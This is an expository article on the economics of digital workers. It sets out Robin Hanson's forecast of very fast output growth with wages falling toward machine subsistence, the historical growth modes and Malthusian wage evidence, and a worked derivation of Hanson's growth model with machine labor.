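# Total output and income per head in a forecast economy of digital workers

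## The forecast and the four quantities it concerns

The economics of digital workers is the study of what happens to production and pay when software can do the jobs that people do. A digital worker is a computer simulation of a human brain, or some other AI system, that can do a human's job and that its owner can copy. The best-known forecast about such workers comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. He expects them to make the world economy grow faster than it ever has, and to push the pay of each worker down to roughly the cost of keeping that worker going. Both can be true because total output can grow while the number of workers sharing it grows faster. Neither claim determines how well humans would live, since people can have income they did not work for.

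### What Hanson forecast

Hanson set out the forecast for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. World output was then doubling about every 15 years. Hanson supposed that another jump in growth like those that came with farming and industry would speed growth up by a factor of 60 to 250, and he put the new doubling time at a week to a month. (These figures do not quite match, since dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks.) If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, output would begin to double every year within three years of the first clear break from trend, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

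For comparison, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that world output will grow by 3.1 percent in 2026. At that rate, output doubles in about 23 years. An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after one year.

Hanson's forecast for human pay depends on whether machines take every task. Some jobs might stay out of their reach, for instance because rich people want other people to serve and entertain them, and pay in those jobs could rise. But if machines take every task, wages fall so far that most humans could not live on what they earn by working. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* also presents a formal model in which wages first rise with the productivity of computers and can later fall as fast as computer prices. The machines would be poor as well, because Hanson expected their numbers to grow even faster than the economy, shrinking wealth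 per machine while total wealth soared. The wealth of humans who own land, or businesses that make and maintain the machines, would grow about as fast as the economy.

How firmly Hanson held all this in 2008 is a little uncertain. He wrote on his blog that the printed opening was too bold. In the magazine he "expects" a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but in his last draft a break "may" come that is just as dramatic as they were. He stood by the numbers, though, and in *The Age of Em*, a book-length account of the same scenario, he wrote that the world economy may double every few weeks (Hanson, 2016).

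Most people who now predict fast growth from AI expect slower growth than Hanson does. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists some of the predictions: 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner; and doublings of the economy in the 2030s from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 or 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. In Hanson's forecast, the economy passes through even the highest rate on their list, a doubling every year, on its way to faster growth.

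### Labor that its owner can copy

Hanson's digital workers are brain emulations, or ems. Engineers would scan one person's brain finely enough to record the parts of every neuron, write a computer model of how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run all the models together. If the scan and the models are accurate enough, the em would do that person's work. Hanson guessed that the first em might cost many billions of dollars to build, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Copying also makes training cheaper, since an employer can train a few ems intensively and then copy the best.

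Arnold Kling, an economist who discussed the essay at Econlib (2008), doubted that anyone could build a working emulation, because a brain depends on all the physical experiences of its body. His objection doesn't undermine the growth forecast if some other kind of machine can do the work. Hanson wrote that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as humans would be enough. A company with one trained AI model can run as many sessions of it as it has chips for, and the argument in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* relies on this link between chips and sessions. Manufacturers can double the number of AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population can grow, so if AI can fully substitute for human workers, the workforce can grow many times faster than it does today.

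The potential number of digital workers is already large. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many AI chips manufacturers could build with the memory that suppliers ship from 2025 through 2027. Running the most capable models day and night, those chips could supply the weekly hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, they could match 8 billion. The projection covers only hours, so it leaves open the harder condition in the forecast, which is what jobs the software can do.

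### Output, output per head, wages and human income

*Total output* is the value of everything the economy produces in a year, whoever or whatever produces it. The buyers need not be human either. A factory that makes chips for other factories adds to total output even if no human ever buys anything from any of them. One of Kling's readers assumed human buyers when asking what a doubling in a month could mean, since the world's population could hardly start spending twice as much so quickly. Kling's answer, that every month the economy would produce twice as much real stuff, was right about the definition.

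*Output per head* is total output divided by a population. If Y is total output, N the number of heads and y output per head, then

Y = N × y,

and it follows that

growth of Y = growth of N + growth of y.

The growth rate of output is the sum of the growth rates of population and output per head. This is exact for continuously compounded rates and a close approximation for small annual rates. If population grows 1 percent a year and output per head grows 2 percent, output grows 3.02 percent. For large changes, it is easier to count doublings, which add exactly. If output doubles five times while the population doubles seven times, output per head halves twice.

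The identity does not specify who is counted in N. Moll and Imas have bet that real output per head in the United States will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033, with only human residents counted. If statisticians also counted AI agents, whose numbers are growing far faster than output, the two economists would be very unlikely to lose. Counting AI agents also requires a convention about working hours. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of the organization's research, gives the estimate behind Li and Bye's 140 to 700 million full-time employees as 33 to 171 million agents. Both figures describe the same hardware, but they differ because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40.

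A *wage* is what one worker earns for labor. In a competitive market it equals the worker's marginal product, the output that one more worker adds, which can be far below the average output per worker. Suppose a bakery with one oven makes 1,000 loaves a day with ten bakers and 1,040 with eleven. The average is now about 95 loaves per baker, but the eleventh baker added only 40. Output would fall by 40 loaves if any one of the eleven left, so the owner will pay each of them at most the value of 40 loaves. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. If AI can do everything human workers do, deploying it widely amounts to a huge increase in the supply of labor, and wages fall unless capital or technology improves enough to make up for it.

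The *labor share* is the fraction of total output that goes to wages. People often take a falling labor share to mean falling pay, but the two are connected only through a third quantity:

average wage = labor share × output per worker.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which labor's share of output falls but average pay does not. In the most extreme of its three scenarios for the United States, the labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, but output is about 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is very nearly 0.60, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned anyway. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, cites this result to support his view that workers can take a smaller share of a much larger economy and lose nothing. He concedes that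 some workers lose even though the average holds steady. In that scenario, people in cognitive occupations lose income while others gain, and restoring the cognitive occupations' total pay would take about 9 percent of output.

The *subsistence wage* is the wage that just covers the cost of keeping a worker alive or running. For a human, this includes expenses such as food and housing. For a small robot worker, Hanson's list includes rent on a tiny body and a few cubic centimeters of space, a few watts of power and cooling, occasional spare parts and a network connection. A wage that is more than enough to keep a machine running can therefore be far too low for a person to live on. Barnett estimates a roughly one in three chance that human wages fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance that they do so within 100 years.

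He adds that he is forecasting wages, not welfare, because people could still live on dividends, government payments or charity. Those belong to the fourth quantity, *human income*, which is everything biological humans receive from wages, capital, land and transfers. Hanson's optimism about humans concerns only this quantity. In Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), he wrote that ems would force most humans to retire, and that the retirees would live comfortably off their investments in the em economy.

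### An invented example

Suppose that ten billion humans produce $150 trillion a year, or $15,000 each. Later, output is 100 times larger, at $15,000 trillion a year. The number of humans is unchanged, but there are also ten trillion digital workers, who receive 90 percent of the output, while humans receive 10 percent. Dollars have the same purchasing power throughout. These figures are made up and are not a forecast. Output would take about 150 years to grow this much at the IMF's rate of 3.1 percent a year, and less than seven months if it doubled every month.

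What is income per head in the later economy?

| Amount divided | Heads | Dollars per head per year |
|---|---|---|
| All output at the start | 10 billion humans | 15,000 |
| All output later | 10 billion humans | 1,500,000 |
| Human income later | 10 billion humans | 150,000 |
| Digital workers' income later | 10 trillion digital workers | 1,350 |
| All output later | 10.01 trillion heads of both kinds | about 1,500 |

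Income per head in this economy can correctly be said to have risen a hundredfold or fallen by nine tenths, depending on who is counted. The first figure divides all output by the number of humans, though humans receive only a tenth of it. The second counts digital workers as well. Output has grown by 6.6 doublings and the combined population by 10.0, so output per head has fallen by 3.3 doublings (the last digits differ because of rounding). The human population has not changed, so output per human has risen by the full 6.6 doublings.

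In the forecast, humans receive $150,000 per head, ten times the starting level. Their share is a tenth of total output, and a share of 1 percent would have kept their income per head unchanged.

If everything the digital workers receive is pay for labor, a human who does the same job equally well can expect about the same pay, $1,350 a year or $3.70 a day, and almost all of the $150,000 has to come from somewhere other than work. The labor share is then at least 90 percent, well above the 60 percent from which Korinek and colleagues start. The share rises while the wage collapses, which is the reverse of the usual worry about AI and the labor share. Hanson expects the same combination among ems, with a larger fraction of world income going to wages and each wage close to subsistence.

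Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, summed up Hanson's position as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots" in a post at Econlib (2011). The economist Julian Simon argued that growing populations make people richer, while Thomas Malthus held that population growth keeps most people poor. The invented example fits the slogan because its numbers were chosen to fit. It assumes, without giving a reason, that digital workers multiply a thousandfold while output grows only a hundredfold. If the two figures were exchanged, each digital worker would be well off. The example does not show whether pay must fall once machines can do every job, or whether $1,350 would leave a digital worker anything after paying for its hardware and power. The 10 percent that goes to humans is also an assumption, as is its division among them. If one human in a hundred owned everything, those hundred million people would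 have $15 million a year each and the rest would have nothing.

Other gaps concern what the numbers mean. The table treats a digital worker as someone who receives an income, but if it is equipment, its earnings belong to its owner and the table should have no line for digital workers. The example also assumes that a dollar buys the same amount before and after, although the price of computing, on which most of the later population would spend its money, may have changed drastically. Even if digital workers have lives that matter, we couldn't tell from the arithmetic whether a world with ten trillion of them at $1,350 each is better or worse than one with ten billion humans at $15,000.

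## What grew in the hunting, farming and industrial eras

Hanson bases his estimate of how fast an economy of digital workers would grow on history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past two million years into three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry. A growth mode is a long period in which total world output doubles at a roughly constant interval. Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before it, and Hanson asked how fast the next would grow if it brought a similar jump. His data are for total output, though, and until about 1500 nearly all the growth in output came from population growth.

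### The doubling times

Hanson revised the paper several times. In the version of May 2000, output doubles about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. To get these numbers he combined an old mode x and a new mode y by the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

With a = 1, the two add up. A higher a makes the economy switch abruptly to the faster mode, and an a close to zero spreads the change over a long time. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming. Hanson explained this value by hunters and farmers competing for the same land and labor. For the change to industry, the best fit has a = 0.094. He suggested that industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

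The world economy has never sustained a doubling time of 6.3 years. In 2000 it was doubling about every 15 years, and in Hanson's formula growth was still speeding up then, midway through a slow transition. He also tried a simple sum of four exponential terms, which gave doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson preferred the formula with the 6.3-year doubling time, but the simple sum did better at predicting twentieth-century growth using only data up to 1900. Output grew 37-fold in the data, while the sum predicted 35-fold growth and the preferred formula predicted 22-fold.

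The doubling time of world output has not moved toward 6.3 years since 2000 either. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. At the IMF's projected growth rate for 2026, the next doubling would take about 23 years.

This affects the forecast because Hanson started from a doubling time of 6.3 years and divided it by the size of an earlier jump. The three jumps he could choose from gave a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. One of them is the jump from the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size had doubled every 34 million years, to human hunters, so it is not a change in economic growth. If the industrial doubling time is about 20 years, the jump from farming to industry was a factor of 45 rather than 144, and the same method gives a next doubling time of one to five months.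 Hanson's own range changed about as much between versions. When he announced the work in June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. By December 2000, his abstract gave "days, not years".

Roodman's curve also fits the totals, but its growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy, without separate modes. If the curve is projected forward, output becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman doesn't take this literally, but thinks it is a reason to doubt that growth will stay as steady as it has been for two centuries.

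### How De Long estimated early output

Nobody recorded world output before modern times. Hanson took most of his figures from the economist Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which multiplies estimates of world population by estimates of income per head. For incomes since 1820, De Long used figures from Angus Maddison, a historian of economic growth. In Maddison's data, world population grew faster when income was higher between 1820 and the Second World War, and each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. De Long assumed that the same relationship held before 1820 and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth.

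Population grew very slowly before 1500, so this method makes income per head very low throughout. De Long's preferred estimates stay between $89 and $143 a year, in 1990 dollars, from one million BC to 1500, while his population figures rise from 125,000 to 425 million. His early output series therefore mostly reflects population growth, and its flat income per head follows from his assumption rather than from measurement.

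This is clearest in the hunting era. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, of about ten thousand people two million years ago. Reaching four million by 10,000 BC took 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which is almost exactly the doubling time Hanson found for output.

Hanson measures output by the number of people the economy could support at a subsistence income. A rich population of one billion and a poor population of fifty billion can have the same output in this unit. If $92, De Long's figure for one million BC, is a subsistence income, world output in 2000 could have supported about 446 billion people, though only 6.3 billion were alive. The difference is due to the rise in income per head, which his curve includes but doesn't show separately.

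There is little to check the early numbers against. De Long noted that most estimates of past population are similar, but not necessarily correct. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review of the available data, covers only two world output series, De Long's and Maddison's. Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for everything before 1500. De Long took his population figures from Michael Kremer, and they rest on the same atlas back to 10,000 BC. Agreement between the two series is therefore weak evidence for either. Hanson later conceded in *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

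### Why better technology produced more people

De Long's method makes sense only if the world before 1800 had a Malthusian economy, in which population grows until income per head returns to subsistence. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark derives this result from three assumptions: birth rates rise with income, death rates fall with it, and a larger population makes everyone poorer because land is limited.

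Suppose farmers in such an economy get a better plow. Harvests grow, and at first each person has more to eat, so more children are born and more of them survive. The additional people share the same land, so they farm smaller plots or worse soil, and each adds less to the harvest than earlier workers did. Income per head falls, but as long as it is above the old level, births exceed deaths and the population keeps growing. The population stops growing when income is back where it was before the plow.

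In a hypothetical valley, 100 people harvest 1,000 bushels of grain a year, and births equal deaths when each person has 10 bushels. Because land is limited, the harvest grows only with the square root of the population. A new plow raises the harvest by 20 percent for any given number of people.

| Stage | People | Total harvest (bushels) | Harvest per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plow | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
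| Just after the plow | 100 | 1,200 | 12.0 |
| Some decades later | 120 | 1,315 | 11.0 |
| In the end | 144 | 1,440 | 10.0 |

A 20 percent improvement in technology has produced 44 percent more people and 44 percent more grain, with no lasting gain in grain per person. If the valley made one such improvement every 480 years, its total harvest would double about every 910 years, which is the pace of Hanson's farming mode. Someone who knew only the totals would see steady exponential growth and could not tell that people were as poor at the end as at the beginning.

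De Long gives similar proportions for the real world in a later essay, *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus*. He estimates that between 3000 BC and 1500, technology improved about sixfold and world population rose 32-fold, from 15 million to 480 million. Under the valley's square-root rule, a sixfold improvement would support 36 times as many people. He puts the typical income at about $2.50 a day at both dates, although the elite of 1500 was far richer than that of 3000 BC. His evidence for poverty includes height, which does not depend on population figures. People in the agrarian age were perhaps four inches shorter than people are now, which suggests that they were badly fed as children.

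In Clark's model, the income to which people return depends only on what determines births and deaths, such as the age at marriage, hygiene and disease, so technology has no effect on it. The model implies that war and bad sanitation raise living standards by killing people, and that better medicine lowers them. Clark concludes that the average person in the farming societies of 1800 lived no better than hunter-gatherers had, and possibly worse.

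### English wages after the Black Death

England has wage records that go back far enough to test this account. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, compared the real wages of unskilled building workers with the size of the population, decade by decade, from 1250 to the 1860s. The simplest version of their model is

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α,

where W is the wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α determines how sharply wages fall when the population grows. With a known α, any change in wages that population can't explain must come from productivity.

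Economists can estimate α from the Black Death of 1348, which killed so many people that its effect on wages should outweigh everything else that happened in those years. Bouscasse and colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level. They estimated α at 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by 62 percent.

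Later events fit the model well. Repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which would be hard to explain if productivity had risen in the meantime. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

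Even after productivity began to grow, wages did not reliably rise with it. Real wages in England fell slightly between 1730 and 1800. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for taking the gains of early industry. Bouscasse and colleagues give a Malthusian explanation, in which rapid population growth pushed wages down about as much as better technology pushed them up.

Clark estimated that English productivity was no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They attribute part of the difference to an error in his series. The two accounts are closer on when growth began. In *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*, the political scientist James Robinson (2023) called their paper largely a reaffirmation of Clark, who dates the start of growth to the 1630s or 1640s. Robinson also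 questioned whether it is realistic to assume competitive labor markets for that time, and Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the assumption is a simplification. Their productivity estimates would not change if employers always underpaid workers by the same proportion. If underpayment slowly became less severe, some of the estimated growth would be spurious, but they expect the error to be small.

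### Incomes above bare survival

A common objection to the Malthusian account is that many people before 1800, especially in north-western Europe, were much richer than survival required. Clark's own figures support this. An English farm laborer earned the equivalent of 18 pounds of wheat a day in 1400 and 9 pounds in 1650, and 2 pounds a day would have kept him fit for work. He also had to feed a family and pay for clothes and shelter, but he was not close to starvation.

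Clark sees no contradiction, because he defines subsistence as the income at which births equal deaths. England's population was stable in both 1400 and 1650, so both wages were subsistence wages by his definition, although one was twice the other. This definition reconciles the model with both wages, but it weakens the model's prediction to the claim that technology alone won't raise incomes permanently. It leaves open whether people will be hungry or fairly comfortable.

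Bouscasse and colleagues go further and show that wages can stay above even this kind of subsistence if productivity keeps growing. The population of England responded to pay very slowly. Real wages rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440, and by their main estimate this added only about 3 percentage points per decade to population growth. After a plague, the population needed more than a century to make up half of its losses. In their model the wage eventually settles where

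log wage = μ / (αγ) + constant.

Here μ is productivity growth per decade and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. The wage is higher when productivity grows faster and lower when population responds more strongly. Their fuller model, which includes capital, has an α of 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution. With that value and productivity growth of 2 percent a decade, the wage would settle about 50 percent above its zero-growth level if γ is 0.09, and at 3.4 times that level if γ is 0.03. They estimate γ at 0.09 when they allow for changes in days worked and 0.03 when they do not, though the lower estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. This version of the Malthusian model allows for prosperous periods such as those of ancient Rome and Song China, which critics have cited as evidence against the model. Once productivity stops growing, wages take several centuries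 to fall back.

De Long's estimate of flat incomes could be badly wrong. Maddison thought that income per head in western Europe rose from $450 in AD 1 to $1,232 in 1820, in 1990 dollars. Clark dismisses this as a guess based on the belief that better technology must have made people better off. But if Maddison was right, and the whole world did as well as western Europe, world income per head would have doubled about one and a half times between AD 1 and 1820, while population doubled about two and a half times. The typical person's income history would then look quite different, but population growth would still account for more than half the growth in total output.

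### Population and income since 1800

De Long's tables make it possible to split each era's growth, counted in doublings, into population and income per head.

| Period | Doublings of population | Doublings of income per head | Doublings of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 BC to 1500 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| 1800 to 2000, standard measure | 2.8 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
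| 1800 to 2000, with new goods | 2.8 | 5.1 | 7.9 |

Income per head accounts for almost none of the growth in output before 1500 and for more than half of it after 1800. The exact share after 1800 depends on an adjustment for new goods. De Long reckoned that about three-quarters of world spending now goes to things that did not exist in 1800, and that ordinary price comparisons miss the benefit of having them. He therefore multiplied the growth in income per head since 1800 by four, which he called "somewhat arbitrary". Hanson used the adjusted series. The adjustment also affects his industrial doubling time, since output doubled about every 15 years between 1950 and 2000 with it and every 18 years without it.

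More recent figures are similar. GlobeChart's *Long-Run GDP per Capita*, a web page that repeats Maddison-based estimates, gives world income per head as $1,102 in 1820 and $15,200 in 2020, in 2011 dollars. Income per head rose nearly 14-fold while population grew almost eightfold. Population growth now accounts for an even smaller share of output growth. Roodman put population growth at about 1 percent a year in 2020 and expected it to slow, so it accounts for at most about a third of the 3.1 percent output growth that the IMF projects for 2026. Growth in income per head accounts for the rest.

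People did respond to industrial growth by having more children who survived. World population grew sevenfold between 1800 and 2000, far faster than in the farming era, but output grew faster still. After the Second World War the link De Long had used broke down, as people in much of the world had fewer children even though they were richer. Land also became less of a constraint. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α in England fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860, mainly because coal and steam replaced energy from land. An additional worker therefore lowered everyone else's pay by less. In *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc point to an opposing effect, that more people produce more ideas, which everyone can use at once.

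Even within a single mode, growth in total output can slow without slowing growth in income per head. Roodman reports that income per head in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 percent a year. Population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If income per head grew at its average rate in both decades, growth in total output fell from about 4.6 to 2.4 percent a year.

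### What a faster mode would mean for incomes

The change from hunting to farming made total output grow about 250 times faster but left income per head about the same, or lower if Clark is right. The change to industry also made output grow much faster, and income per head rose at least eightfold in two centuries. Someone who extrapolates total output can argue for another jump in growth, but these two precedents don't settle whether income per head would rise too. Output could double every two weeks, or every five months, with income per head either flat or rising.

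In England, wages stayed above subsistence for long periods because the population took generations to respond to them. Owners of digital workers could respond far more quickly, by making another copy whenever a copy earned more than it cost to run. In the formula of Bouscasse and colleagues, this is a very large γ. Productivity growth μ might also be very large, and the English evidence suggests that wages would depend on which of the two increases more. If γ does, wages end up close to their floor, wherever that is for digital workers.

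The result also depends on α. English wages fell when the population grew because workers shared a fixed amount of land. In an economy where almost every input can grow with the number of workers, α would be close to zero and copying alone would do little to lower pay. The history of total output provides no estimate of α or γ for such an economy, so forecasting wages requires a model of how machines and people work together.

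## Hanson's growth model with machine workers

Hanson built a formal model to forecast wages as well as output. Hanson (1998) announced it on a mailing list under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and later writers usually date the finished paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, to 2001. In the simplest version of the model, machines that can do any human job raise annual growth in world output from 4.3 to 45 percent and make wages halve every two years. The falling price of computers causes both effects.

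### The production function

A production function is a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. Hanson used a standard type, the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U.

| Symbol | Meaning | Hanson's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Total output per year | the model's result |
| A | General level of technology | grows 1 percent a year |
| H | Human labor | grows 1.5 percent a year |
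| U | Labor by machines that can replace humans | zero until such machines pay |
| K | All capital except computers, including education | adjusts to its return |
| M | Ordinary computers, which help workers but can't replace them | adjusts to its return |
| P | Price of a computer of either kind | halves every two years |
| I | Interest rate that investors demand | constant |
| α, β, γ | Exponents of labor, capital and ordinary computers | 0.25, 0.5, 0.02 |

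Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to one input. Ten percent more labor raises output by about 2.4 percent, while ten percent more ordinary computers raise it by only 0.2 percent. The three exponents sum to 0.77, so doubling all the inputs raises output by about 71 percent. Returns to scale are decreasing, as they would be if production also needed a fixed factor such as land.

Because L is a simple sum, humans and machine workers are perfect substitutes, so one unit of U can replace one human in any job. Ordinary computers (M) are a separate input, and more of them make every worker more productive. The economy can consume its output, add to K, or buy computers at price P and use them as either M or U.

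### How the price of computers comes to set the wage

In this model, the competitive wage equals the marginal product of labor, αY/L. Before there are machine workers, L is just the human workforce, so the wage is a quarter of output per human worker and rises at the same rate.

Suppose that a machine worker costs $100,000 and the interest rate is 10 percent. Someone who buys one gives up $10,000 a year in interest. The machine also loses value, because next year's computers will be cheaper. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7 percent a year, or about $34,700 a year on this machine. The machine therefore has to earn about $44,700 a year to be worth buying. In general, investors break even when

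wage = (I + d) × P,

where d is the rate at which computer prices fall.

If human workers earn $30,000 a year, nobody builds machine workers. But wages are rising and computers are getting cheaper, so eventually the wage reaches (I + d) × P, the yearly cost of a machine worker. From then on, whenever the wage is above that cost, investors add machine workers until it falls back. A human doing the same work can't charge more. With I and d constant, the wage falls as fast as P, and in the example it would be about $22,300 two years later. Even if demand for labor is growing very fast, it leads to more machines, not higher pay.

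### From 4.3 to 45 percent a year

The growth rate of output is the growth rate of technology plus the growth of each input multiplied by its exponent. If g is the growth rate of output, K also has to grow at g, since otherwise its return, βY/K, would drift away from the interest rate. Ordinary computers grow faster, at g + d, because investors buy more of them as they get cheaper. While all workers are human, labor grows at 1.5 percent, and therefore

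g = 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.5g + 0.02(g + 0.347).

Solving for g gives 0.0207/0.48, or 4.3 percent a year, and output doubles every 16 years.

Once investors build machine workers, labor also grows at g + d. The equation becomes

g = 0.01 + 0.5g + 0.27(g + 0.347),

and g is 0.1036/0.23, or 45 percent a year. Output doubles every 18 months. (These are continuous rates. Over a full year, 45 percent compounds to 57 percent.) Growth is faster for two reasons. Falling computer prices now have a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.02, because they make labor cheaper too. The divisor has also dropped from 0.48 to 0.23, because labor has become something the economy can build more of when output rises.

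The growth rates of wages and the machine workforce follow directly from the model, though Hanson doesn't calculate them. Wages fall by 35 percent a year, again as a continuous rate, and the machine workforce grows by 45 + 35 = 80 percent a year. In two years, output grows about 2.5-fold, the machine workforce grows about 4.9-fold and the wage halves. Labor's share of output stays at 25 percent throughout, so workers' total earnings also grow about 2.5-fold.

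Both results depend on how fast computer prices fall. If they stopped falling, d would be zero and the wage would stop falling too. Output would grow at 0.01/0.23, or 4.3 percent a year, which happens to be the same rate as before machine workers existed. If computer prices fell by 15 percent a year, output would grow by about 23 percent and wages would fall by 16 percent each year. In this model, very fast growth therefore requires machine workers to keep getting cheaper, even once they are plentiful.

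### If some jobs stay human

Hanson represents jobs that customers want only humans to do by letting human labor keep an exponent of 0.05. If machines take over the other 0.20, as they must for his figures to come out, their exponent together with ordinary computers is 0.22. Growth is then

(0.01 + 0.05 × 0.015 + 0.22 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.22) = 31 percent a year,

and output doubles in 27 months.

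Human wages now rise by about 30 percent a year because they depend on a fixed 5 percent share of output, divided among a population that grows only 1.5 percent a year. Machine workers can't enter the jobs humans hold, so machine pay still follows the price of computers.

| Yearly change, continuous rates | Humans do all the jobs | Machines can do every job | Some jobs stay human |
|---|---|---|---|
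| Total output | +4.3% | +45% | +31% |
| Machine workers | none | +80% | +66% |
| Human wage | +2.8% | −35% | +30% |
| Machine wage | none | −35% | −35% |

The 30 percent is a growth rate, and human pay would start from a lower level. Human labor's share of output has fallen from 25 to 5 percent, so output per human has to grow fivefold before wages return to their earlier level. That takes about five years at these rates. After that, wages would be higher than ever, even with human labor's share at 5 percent.

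This variant slows growth by a third and reverses the wage forecast for humans, so the results depend heavily on the 5 percent share for human service. The Cobb-Douglas function keeps that share constant however abundant everything else becomes. If people spent a shrinking part of their income on human service, wages would rise more slowly or fall. Rival models of full automation give different results for such shares.

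### Why wages can rise for a long time first

In the simplest version, machines go from doing none of the human jobs to being able to do all of them at once. Hanson also built a version in which automation advances gradually along a continuum of jobs. He orders the jobs from 0 to 1 by a, the number of computers needed to match one person. Computers do all the jobs below some border b, and humans do the rest. As computers get cheaper, b rises.

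Every job complements all the others, so when computers do the bookkeeping better or more cheaply, the people who run the warehouse become more valuable. But computers also push people out of the jobs at the border. The human wage combines both effects:

wage = ρ × (1 − b) × Y/H.

Here ρ is the combined exponent of all the jobs, and 1 − b is the fraction of jobs that humans still do. Wages rise as long as output per human grows by a larger percentage than that fraction shrinks.

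Wages can rise for a long time before they fall because the same yearly advance in automation takes a larger share of human jobs as fewer remain. Suppose computers take over one percent of all jobs each year. When humans do 90 percent of the jobs, they lose about 1.1 percent of theirs in a year, and 2.8 percent growth in output per human more than makes up for it. When humans do only 10 percent, they lose a tenth of theirs in a year, and output per human would have to grow by more than 10 percent to keep their pay level. Growth does speed up as computers do more of the jobs, so when wages start to fall depends on whether growth or the rate of job loss speeds up more.

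Hanson supposes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per human grows 22 percent a year, computers go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years. He doesn't say what happens to wages in that time, but it follows from the equation. Output per human grows 2.25-fold and the human fraction falls to a third of what it was, so wages fall by a quarter.

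Whether wages eventually fall or keep rising depends on the jobs that are hardest for computers. At the border between human and machine work, employers are indifferent between one person and the number of computers that can do the same work, so the wage also equals the cost of using that many computers. That number measures people's advantage in the job. If the advantage has an upper limit, wages fall nearly as fast as computer prices once it stops rising. If there are always further jobs in which the advantage is much larger, wages can keep rising. A third version of the model, which separates hardware from software and schooling from raw labor, gives the same results for wages.

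Wages have risen along with automation for two centuries. This is good evidence that machines have complemented human labor so far, but the model predicts the same history in all of these cases, whether or not wages later collapse.

### The assumptions that carry the result

The model requires a constant interest rate within each period of steady growth. Hanson justifies this by assuming that all investors discount the future in the same way and consume a constant fraction of output. But if the rate starts near ordinary levels, it can't stay the same after machine workers arrive. At 10 percent interest, the stock of ordinary capital is worth five years of output. Increasing it by 45 percent a year would take more than twice the economy's output. Output can cover the investment only if the interest rate is above about 33 percent.

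The interest rate would therefore have to jump during the transition, and Hanson notes that wages could avoid falling with computer prices while interest rates rise very rapidly. If the rate rose from 10 to 50 percent, (I + d) would grow from 0.447 to 0.847, and the wage at any given computer price would be 1.9 times as high, but falling computer prices would cancel this increase in just under two years. Output would also grow more slowly than 45 percent a year until interest rates settled.

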